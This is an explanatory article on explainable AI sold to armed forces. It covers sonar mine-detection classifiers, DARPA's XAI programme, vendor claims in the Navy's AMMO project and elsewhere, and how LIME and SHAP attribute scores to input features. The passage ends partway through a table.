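# Explainable AI sold to armed forces, and the limits of explaining black-box decisions after the fact

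## Black-box decisions and explanations made afterwards

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is a branch of computer science that looks for ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Armed forces have a direct interest in it because they use AI to detect targets, predict equipment failures and recommend actions, and an officer who acts on an output may have to answer for the result. Many of these systems are black-box models, which means people cannot follow how they get from input to output because the model is secret, too complex or both. Explanations of such models usually come from a second procedure run on the finished model.

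Suppose an underwater drone is surveying a shipping lane with sonar. It sends out sound at a shallow angle and builds a picture of the seabed from the echoes. *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Natarajan and Nambiar, 2024) describes how an object on the bottom reflects the sound and shows up as a bright highlight, with a dark shadow behind it where the sound did not reach. Software on the drone labels one such object "mine", with a score of 0.93. Somebody now has to send a diver, fire a disposal charge or reroute ships, and the officer in charge asks why the software chose that label.

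This invented scene has a real setting. In May 2026 the US Navy was searching for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) reported a contract worth up to $99.7 million with Domino Data Lab for software that retrains the detection models on the Navy's underwater drones. Domino says it has cut the time for an update from as much as six months to days. Divers and underwater drones have since cleared mines from the strait, according to *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen, 2026). Faster retraining makes the officer's question harder to answer, since crews have less time to learn where each new version fails.

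### From a sonar image to a score

The military name for such software is automatic target recognition, and most of it now rests on neural networks. A neural network is a formula with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, write it as $y = f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is a patch of sonar image, $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $y$ is the output. During training, a program feeds in images that people have already labelled, measures the error $\mathcal{L}$, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces it:

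$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. After many rounds the designers freeze the parameters, and the network can then score images that were not in its training data. Images that score above a threshold get the label "target". The usual threshold is 0.5, but the training method Moore and colleagues used leaves the scores poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.93 need not mean a 93% chance of a mine. They therefore picked the threshold that best balanced missed targets against false alarms.

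Why not answer the officer by listing the parameters? A very small network shows the trouble. In 1988 Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained networks to tell the echo of a metal cylinder, a stand-in for a mine, from the echo of a rock; their recordings survive as the data set *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*. Each echo consists of sixty numbers, one for the energy in each frequency band. In one version, twelve intermediate or "hidden" units each take a weighted sum of all sixty and pass it through an S-shaped function $\sigma$ that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each of two output units, one for cylinder and one for rock, then does the same with the twelve results:

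$$h_j = \sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{60} w_{ji}x_i\Big), \qquad s_k = \sigma\Big(c_k + \sum_{j=1}^{12} v_{kj}h_j\Big)$$

That makes 758 parameters, few enough to print on a couple of pages. The officer could look up the weight between the seventeenth frequency band and the fourth hidden unit and learn nothing about the object, because the weight has an effect only in combination with hundreds of others. Current networks have millions of parameters, sometimes billions. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, grant that a printout of every weight and activation is in a literal sense a true account of the decision, but say that for all but trivial problems it is "neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful".

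### Secrecy, missing expertise and mismatch

Complexity is only one reason the officer may get no answer. Jenna Burrell, in the 2016 article *How the machine thinks*, separated three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, lack of technical knowledge among the people affected, and a mismatch between how a machine-learning model computes and how people reason. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, applied the distinction to targeting in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) and expected military systems to have all three.

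In defence, secrecy may come from the state that classifies a system or from the company that hides its product's workings from its own customer. A security clearance or a better contract can lift it, and training can supply missing knowledge. Neither access nor training helps with the mismatch between the system's calculations and human concepts. An engineer with full access and a doctorate still faces intermediate steps that correspond only partly, or not at all, to concepts like "shadow" or "cylinder". A vendor who opens its code to inspectors has dealt with secrecy but may not have reduced the mismatch. Sullivan regards the mismatch as the most serious of the three problems, and it is the one explanation software is meant to solve.

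### What counts as an explanation

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. Natarajan and Nambiar applied one such procedure, LIME, to a sonar classifier whose categories included mines. LIME alters parts of the image, records how the score changes, and marks the parts that affected it most. An interpretable model needs no separate procedure because it is simple enough for its own workings to serve as the explanation. A short decision tree, for instance, might label an object a mine if its shadow is longer than a set length and its highlight is narrower than a set width. An officer could trace the branch that led to the label.

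Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output ("This object scored 0.93 because of its shadow"), while a global one covers the model's behaviour in general ("The model relies mainly on shadows"). People easily infer a global explanation from a local one, but this is unsafe. Sheh and Monteath point out that a post-hoc explanation may hold only near the decision it describes, and that in general the only way to find out where it stops holding is to probe the model with more inputs.

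For accountability, the most important property of an explanation is faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model computed rather than just sounding plausible. Sheh and Monteath compare explaining a single decision to drawing a curve through a single data point. Countless curves fit the point and countless explanations fit the decision, but only one explanation matches the process that produced the decision. The person reading an explanation may be unable to tell whether it is the right one.

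Sonar is a good example because its classifiers have a known weakness, which is that they can rely on the seabed around an object. Basha and Nambiar (2025), in *Supervised Contrastive Machine Unlearning of Background Bias in Sonar Image Classification*, trained a standard image network on some 2,500 real and simulated sonar images of ships, planes, mines, people and bare seafloor. It recognised all 80 mines in the test set, and its overall accuracy was 99%, but LIME's highlights fell heavily on the seabed around the objects. When they retrained the network to suppress background features, overall accuracy stayed at 99%. The test score therefore did not show how much each network relied on the seabed, presumably because the test images came from the same collections as the training images and showed the same sort of seabed.

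Suppose most mines in the training images for the drone's classifier lay on rippled sand, so the ripples drive the score, and a separate program, built to imitate analysts' notes, supplies the reason "compact highlight with a long, regular shadow, consistent with a bottom mine". The officer sees the highlight and the shadow in the image and accepts the reason. Engineers later paste the same object onto an image of mud, and the score falls to 0.2. A patch of rippled sand with nothing on it scores 0.8. The written reason described the object correctly but was wrong about what produced the score, so the officer was not warned that the drone will miss mines on mud.

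A faithful explanation can look worse than an unfaithful one. If a network relies on the seafloor, an accurate heat map will highlight empty sand, which most officers would take for a malfunction. Basha and Nambiar describe highlights on the seafloor both as misleading and as evidence of hidden bias in the model. These readings conflict for any one map, because if the network does rely on the sand, the map is accurate and the fault is in the network. Basha and Nambiar also tuned LIME to give more object-centred results, but an explainer tuned this way may produce reassuring maps for a faulty network too.

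### Who asks, and for what

Other people besides the officer will want to know why the system gave the object its label. Matt Turek took over DARPA's explainable AI programme in 2019. His slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, list the audiences for explanations by stage of a system's life, from the experts who design and debug it, through acceptance tests and use by service members and commanders, to after-action and regulatory reviews. For the supposed mine, these audiences' demands might be as follows.

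| Who asks | Question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What in the training images led to this score? | To debug the model |
| Tester | Does the model respond to the object on every kind of seabed the navy will search? | To accept or reject the system |
| Operator | Should I believe this label now? | To decide what to do next |
| Commander | What grounds did we have for acting? | To justify the order |
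| Investigator | What caused the error, and who could have prevented it? | To assign responsibility |

One explanation rarely serves all five. An operator can read a heat map in a second or two, and it may help them notice that the software is responding to a patch of sand, but the developer can learn little from it about what caused the fault. Sheh and Monteath give the example of an autonomous military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know which parts of the image mattered. They would also want to know how the training data led to the mistake, because that could help them predict where else the system will make it.

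The audiences may even need opposite things. When the purpose is to make a robot comfortable to work with, Sheh and Monteath think an explanation the user will accept may be better than the true one, as long as it predicts the robot's behaviour well enough. For forensic and compliance work, they require the true reason. A commander's justification is hard to place in either category, because it has to be short enough to use but becomes worthless if an investigator later finds that the model computed something else.

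### DARPA's programme

Demands like these led to the first large defence research effort on explainable AI, a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military. DARPA began planning the programme in 2015, started the research in 2017 and ended it in 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Early AI programs had been easier to explain because they reasoned with explicit logical rules and could print the steps they had taken, but they worked poorly on real-world problems. Machine learning worked better, but its models are harder to explain because they build their own internal representations.

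The programme's founder, David Gunning, presented the plan to prospective bidders in August 2016. His slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), listed what a user would ask of an AI system: why it did that, why not something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. The aim was to let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" matters because an explanation that raises trust in a bad recommendation does harm. The programme was meant to help the person who depends on the output, such as an intelligence analyst sorting through flagged items or an operator directing autonomous vehicles, more than the engineer who built the model.

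DARPA chose eleven development teams. Universities led seven of them (UC Berkeley, UCLA, Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon, UT Dallas, Texas A&M and Rutgers), and Charles River Analytics, PARC, SRI International and Raytheon BBN led the other four, according to a second *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* briefing (Gunning, 2017). Five teams worked on data analysis, three on autonomous systems and three on both. A twelfth team, under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. User studies ran alongside the technical research and eventually drew about 12,700 participants.

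Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe three strategies:

- **Interpretable models** learn a structure that people can read, such as a list of rules or a set of causal relations. The UT Dallas team worked on probabilistic logic of this kind.
- **Deep explanation** alters a neural network so that it learns more recognisable features or generates explanations along with its outputs. One example from the 2017 briefing identifies a downy woodpecker by its black and white plumage and the red spot on its crown.
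- **Model induction** treats any finished model as a black box, experiments on it, and infers a simpler model that approximates its behaviour. LIME belongs here.

The three approaches differ in how faithfully they explain a decision. An interpretable model is its own explanation, while model induction is always post hoc. Some deep explanation methods inspect the network that made the decision. For example, researchers at MIT matched individual units in an image network to things people can name. Other methods extend image captioning by training a second network to write explanations, but Gunning and Aha note that this network can do so without identifying the features the original network used. The woodpecker's red crown may then be a fact about woodpeckers that played no part in the classification. Sheh and Monteath, who wrote while the programme was still running, saw no guarantee that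 even explanations drawn from inside a network come from the same operations as the decision.

The portfolio rested on the assumption that accuracy trades off against explainability. Gunning's 2016 chart put deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the other. The explainability axis was labelled "notional", so the positions reflected the experts' impression rather than measurements. Sonar research gives that impression some support. Without hidden units, Gorman and Sejnowski's network reduces to weighted sums of the sixty frequency bands, which a person can more or less read. That version classified 73.1% of test echoes correctly, compared with 90.4% for the version with twelve hidden units. Moore and colleagues compared fourteen much larger networks on seabeds from three locations and found that extra capacity often improved recognition substantially and never harmed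 it.

But the trade-off does not always hold. Gorman and Sejnowski's network was no more accurate with twenty-four hidden units than with twelve (89.2%). A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each echo the label of the most similar stored example and can therefore show which example it relied on, reached 82.7% on the same data, though perhaps with a different split into training and test sets. In DARPA's programme, the Berkeley team used an explanation technique to check whether a network was using the right evidence, and Turek reports that this raised accuracy on aircraft images from 87.5% to 88.9%. This small gain shows that explanation can improve accuracy, but the network was still a deep one, so the result does not show that an interpretable model would have matched it. Advocates of interpretable models deny that high-stakes uses need a black box at all.

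DARPA's 2016 framework proposed judging explanations by user satisfaction, the user's understanding of the system, task performance, appropriate trust and, for extra credit, the ability to correct errors. These all measure the user. Testing whether users can predict the system's next output would expose some unfaithful explanations, but none of the measures compares an explanation directly with the model's computation.

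## What companies sell to armed forces as explainable AI

Companies were selling explanation software before DARPA's programme ended. In-Q-Tel, the venture fund for US intelligence agencies, first invested in the Californian company Fiddler AI in 2019, and a year later the Canadian start-up DarwinAI announced a collaboration with Lockheed Martin. Armed forces can now buy heat maps for sonar classifiers, forecasts of aircraft failures, and language-model agents, all sold as explainable.

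A supplier that calls its product "explainable" may be making any of at least four claims: that it helps engineers find a model's faults, that it warns them when incoming data stop resembling the training data (a change known as drift), that it gives users reason to trust the model, or that it can account for a particular decision. Sales pages tend not to distinguish these claims, though they need different evidence. A fault-finding tool works if the next version of the model makes fewer mistakes, but an account of a decision has to match what the model computed.

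### Project AMMO

The best-documented customer is the US Navy's mine-hunting force. In May 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, asked companies for tools to keep the recognition models on underwater drones up to date. It chose five firms from 30 proposals: Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that DIU's contracts with them were worth up to $7.5 million. The project is called AMMO, which participants expand in at least three ways, including Domino's "Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations".

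Developers such as Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory build the software that recognises mines, according to Edwards in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*. The five companies supply supporting tools. Domino runs the shared platform on which the developers train and release models, Latent AI shrinks the models to fit the drones' hardware, and Fiddler monitors them in use and explains their outputs.

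Fiddler's software takes sonar images and the labels and scores a model gave them. It marks the parts of a chosen image that influenced its label, and for whole batches it charts drift and sends alerts. The Defense Innovation Unit's catalogue entry, *Fiddler Labs — AMMO*, lists "advanced image explainability" as a feature and faster troubleshooting as a benefit, but includes no measure of how good the explanations are.

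Verdict (2024) reported that all five firms had deployed their parts of the system by April 2024, and on 17 June DIU announced "success memos" for them. A success memo records that a prototype met its goals and makes it eligible for production contracts without a new competition. Fiddler AI says the government's acceptance tests checked whether its software functioned, was secure and could be deployed automatically. Software could pass all three tests even if its heat maps highlighted the wrong part of every image.

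Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) described a later, larger award under APFIT, a Pentagon scheme for buying new technology quickly. Fiddler announced the same award as *Fiddler is Selected for DoD's APFIT Award to Accelerate Mission-Critical AI*, though according to the announcement Domino is the prime contractor and Fiddler a partner. Neither company has disclosed Fiddler's share. Domino also won the April 2026 contract, worth up to $99.7 million, and Stone names no other supplier in his report on it. The Navy has therefore paid more for AMMO at each stage, which is good evidence that it values the system as a whole but weak evidence about the explanations inside it.

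### From six months to a few days

AMMO's headline result is a 97% cut in the time needed to update a model. It comes from a naval exercise in the autumn of 2023, where sailors collected sensor data, developers trained new models on a wider range of threats, and the updated models went back to the operators. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the time fell from six months to a few days. Other accounts give different numbers. Where a source gives no percentage, the one in the table's last column is calculated from the source's figures.

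| Source | Task | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIU, in Defense Daily | Updating a model | 6 months | A few days | 97% |
| A DIU officer, in Bloomberg | Deploying a model | 6 months | Under a week | Over 96% |
| Domino Data Lab (2024) | Deploying a model | 6 months | 2 weeks | 92% |
| Domino Data Lab (2024) | Retraining a model | 12 months | 2 weeks | 96% |
| Domino's later case study | Deploying a model | 6 months | 6 days | 97% |
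| Domino's later case study | Retraining a model | 12 months | 6 days | 98% |

Most of the differences disappear when deployment and retraining are treated separately. A 97% reduction from six months leaves about five and a half days, so DIU's 97% and the six days for deployment in Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* are the same result. Retraining took longer to begin with, and Domino's chief operating officer was probably using the retraining figures when he told Reuters that the Navy could be ready "in a week rather than a year".

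Domino published the two-week figure on the day DIU announced "a few days" for the same project. Domino does not explain its figure, but it may describe the contractors' ordinary pace at that point, while DIU may have quoted the best result from the exercise. The later case study repeats Domino's sentence almost word for word but changes two weeks to six days. Latent AI claims both a 97% cut and an "18x" reduction in update time, but an eighteenfold reduction is a cut of only 94% and would leave an update taking ten days.

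Several suppliers also claim the same achievement. Fiddler credits itself with helping in the headline of its case study, *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* (PMS 408 is the Navy office that runs the programme), and Latent AI titled its own "Latent AI reduces model update time from months to days". Both companies acknowledge in the text that their product was one part of a larger system.

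It is unclear how much of the saving explanations could account for. Bloomberg reports that crews used to take a drone out of the sea to change its model, and now send the new model over a remote link when the drone surfaces. Domino similarly says in *Mean time to effect* (2026) that the project separated software updates from the hardware's maintenance schedule. These are improvements in delivery. Explanations could have saved time earlier, when engineers work out why a model is failing and which images to add. DIU could have measured that saving by giving two teams the same faulty model, only one of them with Fiddler's heat maps, and timing the repair, but nobody has published such a comparison.

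Speed also has little to do with whether a model is right for the right reasons. If a classifier mistakes rippled sand for a mine and the new training images have the same bias, the Navy will get another biased classifier in six days. Bloomberg's other figures cover the whole operation, in which searching the seabed took half as long and missions needed ten fewer sailors and ended two days sooner. An accurate detector with no explanations could have produced the same gains.

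### Finding faults and noticing drift

The case for explanation tools is strongest when engineers use them. Fiddler's government sales page, *Strengthening National Security with Fiddler's Mission-Critical AI for Government Solutions*, gives the example of a model that mistook sonar images of planes for ships. If a heat map suggests that the model is responding to, say, a long shadow, an engineer can add more images of planes with long shadows, retrain the model and run the test again. The new test score shows whether the repair worked, so a misleading heat map wastes only an afternoon of the engineer's time.

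The engineer in this example already knows that the label is wrong. An operator at sea does not, and has no test score to check afterwards, so success in the laboratory does not carry over to missions. The public record also lacks an example from the Navy's own models. Fiddler says its explanations guided AMMO's developers, and DIU says the tool helped with root-cause analysis, but neither describes a fault that an explanation uncovered. The best support comes from outside the project, where DARPA's Berkeley team made a network slightly more accurate by checking what evidence it used.

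Kitware, an American open-source software company, serves the same need for people who test models. It maintains XAITK, a toolkit that grew out of DARPA's programme. The toolkit includes a library that takes an image and a classifier or object detector and returns a saliency map, displayed as a heat map. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has funded work on XAITK under JATIC, a programme that builds shared tools for testing AI. Because Kitware's code is public, testers can see how it produced a map and other laboratories can repeat the test, but the map may still misrepresent how the model reached its output.

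Drift monitoring needs no explanation of any single output. Inside a neural network, each image becomes a list of numbers called an embedding, and images that look alike to the network have similar lists. Monitoring software can sort the training images into clusters by their embeddings and then count how new images fall into the same clusters. If $p_k$ is the share of training images in cluster $k$ and $q_k$ the share of new ones, a simple measure of drift is

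$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

$D$ runs from 0, when the two mixtures are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Suppose 80% of the training images show rippled sand, 15% rock and 5% mud, and a new mission brings back 10% sand, 10% rock and 80% mud. Then $D = \frac{1}{2}(0.70 + 0.05 + 0.75) = 0.75$, and the software can warn the crew before anyone has labelled the new images. Fiddler has its own patented method, and also uses a technique called UMAP to draw a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, where engineers can see a new group of images forming.

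The Navy has this problem. A DIU official told Bloomberg that the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the one off Hawaii, and that the AI has to adapt. If a classifier learned from rippled seabed, an alarm that it is now seeing mud may be more useful to an officer than a plausible reason for one label. But the alarm detects changes in the inputs, not mistakes, so a harmless change in sonar settings could set it off and a mine built to look like an ordinary rock might barely affect it. DIU says Fiddler demonstrated the product in secure government cloud systems, but DIU has not published how often the alarms are right.

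### Trust among operators and mechanics

When Fiddler announced the success memo, it said that image explanations help model developers "and in the future, mission operators" to understand and trust a model's decisions. In its later case study, the company says that explainability helped both Navy developers and mission operators do so. The product may have reached operators in between, but Fiddler cites no trial with them.

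Domino bases its own trust claim mostly on speed, arguing that decision-makers can have "higher confidence" in what the drones report because the Navy can update models faster. Commodore Shaun Lieb, who commanded the task force involved, said his people had updated their models "while simultaneously remaining confident in their performance". His testimony carries some weight because his sailors used the system, but it doesn't show whether they are less confident when the model is wrong, which is what matters for safety. The endorsements in Fiddler's announcement are weaker evidence because they come from a director at In-Q-Tel, a fund that owns part of Fiddler, and from executives at Domino and Latent AI.

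Virtualitics, a company in Pasadena, California, sells to a different group of users, the people who maintain aircraft and missiles. In 2022 Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the US bomber and land-based missile forces, agreed to use Virtualitics software to predict aircraft failures and match technicians to jobs (Daigle, 2022). The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center chose Virtualitics Predict for maintaining the Minuteman III, the country's land-based nuclear missile. In promoting that award, the company said it now served "two legs of the US nuclear triad". The software forecasts maintenance needs and has no role in launches.

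The largest published contract came in October 2024, when the Air Force awarded Virtualitics a five-year deal that the company valued at more than $46 million (Virtualitics, 2024). Defense Daily's *Air Force Awards Virtualitics $46 Million To Bring AI To Weapons Maintenance* reported that the software would go to Air Force wings at many US sites. The software combines data on spare parts, staff and equipment into risk levels, and uses them to plan repairs. The company says the contract covers "multiple weapon systems" but does not name them. A later contract with the 2nd Marine Aircraft Wing covers the MV-22 Osprey. ExecutiveBiz's *Virtualitics Awarded Marine Corps MV-22 Osprey Readiness Contract* repeats the company's claim that the system has "explainable AI features to support maintenance decisions".

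Maintenance is a favourable setting for such features because a mechanic can inspect the part. For example, the software might give a hydraulic pump a 70% chance of failing within a month and list low pressure readings as the main reason. If the mechanic opens the pump and finds a worn seal, that supports the forecast. But it is weak evidence for the listed reason, since the model may have raised the score because the aircraft came from a base with older pumps. If the mechanic finds no wear and replaces the pump to be safe, nobody will learn whether it would have failed. Over hundreds of aircraft, though, the Air Force could compare unplanned repairs and the share of aircraft fit to fly before and after it adopted the software.

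The contract announcements contain no such comparison. Repeat business is a better sign that the customer is satisfied. Defense and Munitions reported that Global Strike Command has renewed and expanded its contract for a related product that plans where to store munitions. But a renewal reflects satisfaction with the product as a whole, which planners may value without reading the explanations.

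Virtualitics is easy to confuse with Air, a separate company that won a contract of up to $200 million in October 2026 to supply software for the US Army's new command-and-control system. Both advertise "AI-native" products for military readiness, and both have worked on the Minuteman III. Air was called Govini until June 2026, according to Edwards (2026), in *Air Books $200M DOW Contract for Army NGC2 Software Delivery*. Air's *Lobbying Registration* (2023) confirms that Air and Govini are the same company and gives its legal name as Poplicus Incorporated. The Army contract is for forecasting supplies and unit readiness, and Edwards does not mention explanations as part of it, so its value does not indicate the size of the market for explainable AI.

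### Accounting for decisions

DarwinAI claimed most directly to show why a model made its decisions. Its platform, GenSynth, analyzed how the parts of a neural network performed on particular tasks. Lockheed Martin (2021) wrote that GenSynth could reveal the critical factors behind a model's decisions, "showing why decisions are made", and so allow better audits. Most of the other benefits Lockheed listed were for developers, such as smaller models and shorter development times.

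The collaboration was at an early stage when DarwinAI (2020) announced it, and Lockheed's chief architect for applied AI said he looked forward to identifying projects that could use the technology. The announcement gave no contract value, and Lockheed's article nine months later named no weapon or programme that used GenSynth. DarwinAI went on to sell visual inspection systems to manufacturers. Apple bought the company in early 2024 (Gurman, 2024, *Apple quietly purchased an AI startup this year*). A source told BetaKit that the deal included the staff, technology and intellectual property (*DarwinAI acquired by Apple amid Big Tech arms race*). Gurman thought Apple might benefit most from the company's methods for making AI models smaller and faster.

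The sale points to a problem for any customer that wants to keep explanations as a record, because an inquiry into a strike or an accident may start years after the decision. If the explanations came from a closed product whose maker no longer exists, investigators may be unable to run it again or find out how it worked.

The French company Numalis focuses on certification. Its tool Saimple mathematically analyses whether a neural network's output stays the same when the input changes within set limits. It also shows which inputs had the most influence. In *Transform AI into a Controlled and Auditable Industrial Asset*, Numalis offers to turn "opaque models" into "certifiable systems" and lists the names of the missile maker MBDA and several French defence bodies, including the procurement agency DGA. The page gives no contract values or results for these organisations.

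It offers to produce "the explainability reports required by Article 15" of the European Union's AI Act. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, while the act's transparency duties are in Article 13. The act also exempts systems that serve only military purposes. A robustness report can be valuable to a missile maker, but it doesn't explain why the system chose a particular target.

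Osborne reports in *MBDA Takes Stake In French AI Validation Specialist* that the missile maker MBDA took a stake in Numalis to strengthen the AI in its future weapons. The investment presumably means MBDA is serious about testing. But it would also create a conflict of interest if Numalis ever had to certify an MBDA weapon for a government, and that government would want a second opinion.

Seekr, an American company, has marketed to the US Army language-model agents that it calls "explainable". These programs carry out tasks in several steps and can write out reasons for what they did. *SNC, Seekr Partner on AI-Enabled Defense Capabilities* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Seekr teamed up with the defence contractor SNC to develop systems for real-time decision support "at the tactical edge", meaning on equipment close to the fighting. The partnership has no record in the field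 yet. An investigator would have plenty of the agents' logs and written reasons to read, but these may not match the computation behind a recommendation. Real-time use also leaves the person deciding very little time to check them.

This fourth claim has the least public evidence. None of these suppliers has cited a military inquiry that used its explanations, or a test of how faithful those explanations are on a fielded system.

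### The gap between marketing and capability

Roy Lindelauf leads the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, where Herwin Meerveld also works. In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) see a "noticeable gap" between what the defence technology industry portrays and what is achievable in military operations. They name Palantir's Gotham, Avalor's Nexus and Helsing's Altra, none of which comes from the suppliers above. They think companies mostly sell ideas and prototypes, which governments buy as if they were finished products.

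Their argument is partly technical. Mission-planning software may use methods that assume small changes in the input lead to small changes in the outcome, which is often untrue in war. They also say that even in object detection, a fairly narrow task, explainability depends heavily on the model's design, its training data and the setting, and often gets worse when the data shift. They do not discuss AMMO, but this point applies directly to it. The Navy retrains its models because the data keep shifting, so the heat maps may be least dependable when a drone has just arrived over an unfamiliar seabed.

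The other part concerns incentives. A company with the resources to build advanced systems can skip the work of making them transparent, or it can do that work and keep the methods secret from competitors. Either way, the armed force cannot see clearly how the system works. Lindelauf and Meerveld propose that companies keep their products closed to the market but let trusted government partners audit them under strict contracts. They also want armed forces to build their own expertise. They have an interest in that conclusion because they head an in-house research centre. They support it with their experience as researchers and give no test results for the three products they name.

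Studies of the industry's publicity support this. *Military demonstrations as digital spectacles* argues that companies such as Palantir and Anduril use product videos to establish themselves as authorities on the future of war. *Demonstrating the Future of War* (Vanderborght and Nadibaidze, 2025) opens with a 2025 talk in which Anduril's founder asked his audience to imagine a Chinese surprise attack on Taiwan. Fiddler also chose its own example, a picture of misclassified planes, though its demonstration is much more modest.

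AMMO's suppliers went through a competition with 30 entries, delivered working software to the Navy, passed government tests and won repeat business, so the charge of selling mere concepts does not fit them. Their tools had also been used commercially for years. Doug Small, a former head of the Navy's Project Overmatch who now advises Latent AI, told Axios that the armed forces could take advantage of what industry had been doing "for a long time". The Navy was unlikely to publish its detection rates or the known weaknesses of its mine hunters while it was looking for mines in the Strait of Hormuz, so better evidence about the explanations may exist in classified files.

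This defence works well for the claims about updating and monitoring models. It works less well for the claims about trust and accountability, because secrecy can explain why the public has seen no evidence but gives no reason to assume that the evidence is favourable. The Navy could test Fiddler's heat maps without publishing anything. Its testers could paste an image of the same mine onto different seabeds, find the cases where the change moved the model's score, and check whether the heat maps had highlighted the seabed in those cases.

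## Explaining a score by its input features

Maintenance software of the kind Virtualitics sells works on tables rather than images. Each row describes one engine or aircraft, and each column, or feature, holds one fact about it, such as a vibration reading or the hours since its last overhaul. A model computes a score from each row. To explain the score, the software produces a feature attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each feature contributed.

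In a hypothetical example, a model gives an engine a 0.90 risk of failing within a month, compared with 0.10 for a typical engine in the fleet. The mechanic wants to know what raised the score and what to repair. A feature attribution can answer the first question without answering the second.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one record, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight. For the engine, the procedure runs like this:

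1. The program makes a few thousand altered copies of the engine's row, replacing different features in each.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the risk.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which shrinks as the copy becomes less like the real engine.
4. It fits a simple model to the weighted results, usually a sum of a few features multiplied by coefficients. The coefficients are the explanation.

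In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f$ is the black-box model, $x$ is the engine's row, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros showing which features the copy kept. $G$ is the family of simple models from which the explanation $g$ is chosen. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps the explanation short, for instance by ruling out any $g$ with more than ten features. $D$ measures how far a copy is from the original, and the width $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weights fall with distance.

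The result depends on $\sigma$, which somebody has to choose. A small value bases the fit mostly on engines almost identical to this one, while a large value also gives weight to engines that have little in common with it. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the record, no sum of features will match it well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest showing the user how well the sum fits the altered copies.

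"Why Should I Trust You?: Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" reports a test of LIME on models that used at most ten features for any one prediction, so the features that mattered were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that LIME can find the right features in simple models, but the test did not check whether it gets the size of each feature's contribution right.

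### SHAP and the absent feature

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights are a matter of rule of thumb. Their alternative, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), borrows from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Let the players join one at a time, credit each with the increase in the payoff when they join, and average the credits over every possible order of joining. In SHAP the players are features and the payoff is the model's score. With $M$ features, feature $i$ receives

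$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a group that has already joined, and $v(S)$ is the score when the model "has" only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the group $S$ comes before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one contribution per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The baseline score plus the contributions must equal the model's actual score. A missing feature must have a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to the score as before, whichever other features are present, its contribution must not decrease.

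The proof takes $v(S)$ as given, but a trained model needs a value in every column, so the program cannot calculate $v(S)$ by leaving vibration out. It has to fill that column with vibration readings from other engines, run the model on each, and average the scores. Those other engines are the baseline, so an "absent" feature is one that takes its values from the baseline.

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019), who both worked at Fiddler, showed how much a feature's contribution depends on the values used to fill in missing features. They imagined a model that scores job applicants for a moving company, giving every man a 1 and every woman a 0. The model ignores a second feature, whether the applicant is a good lifter. In the data, 90% of applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the contributions are as follows.

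| Source of the values for absent features | "Male" | "Good lifter" |
|---|---|---|
| Only records that match the known features | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All records | 0.10 | 0.00 |
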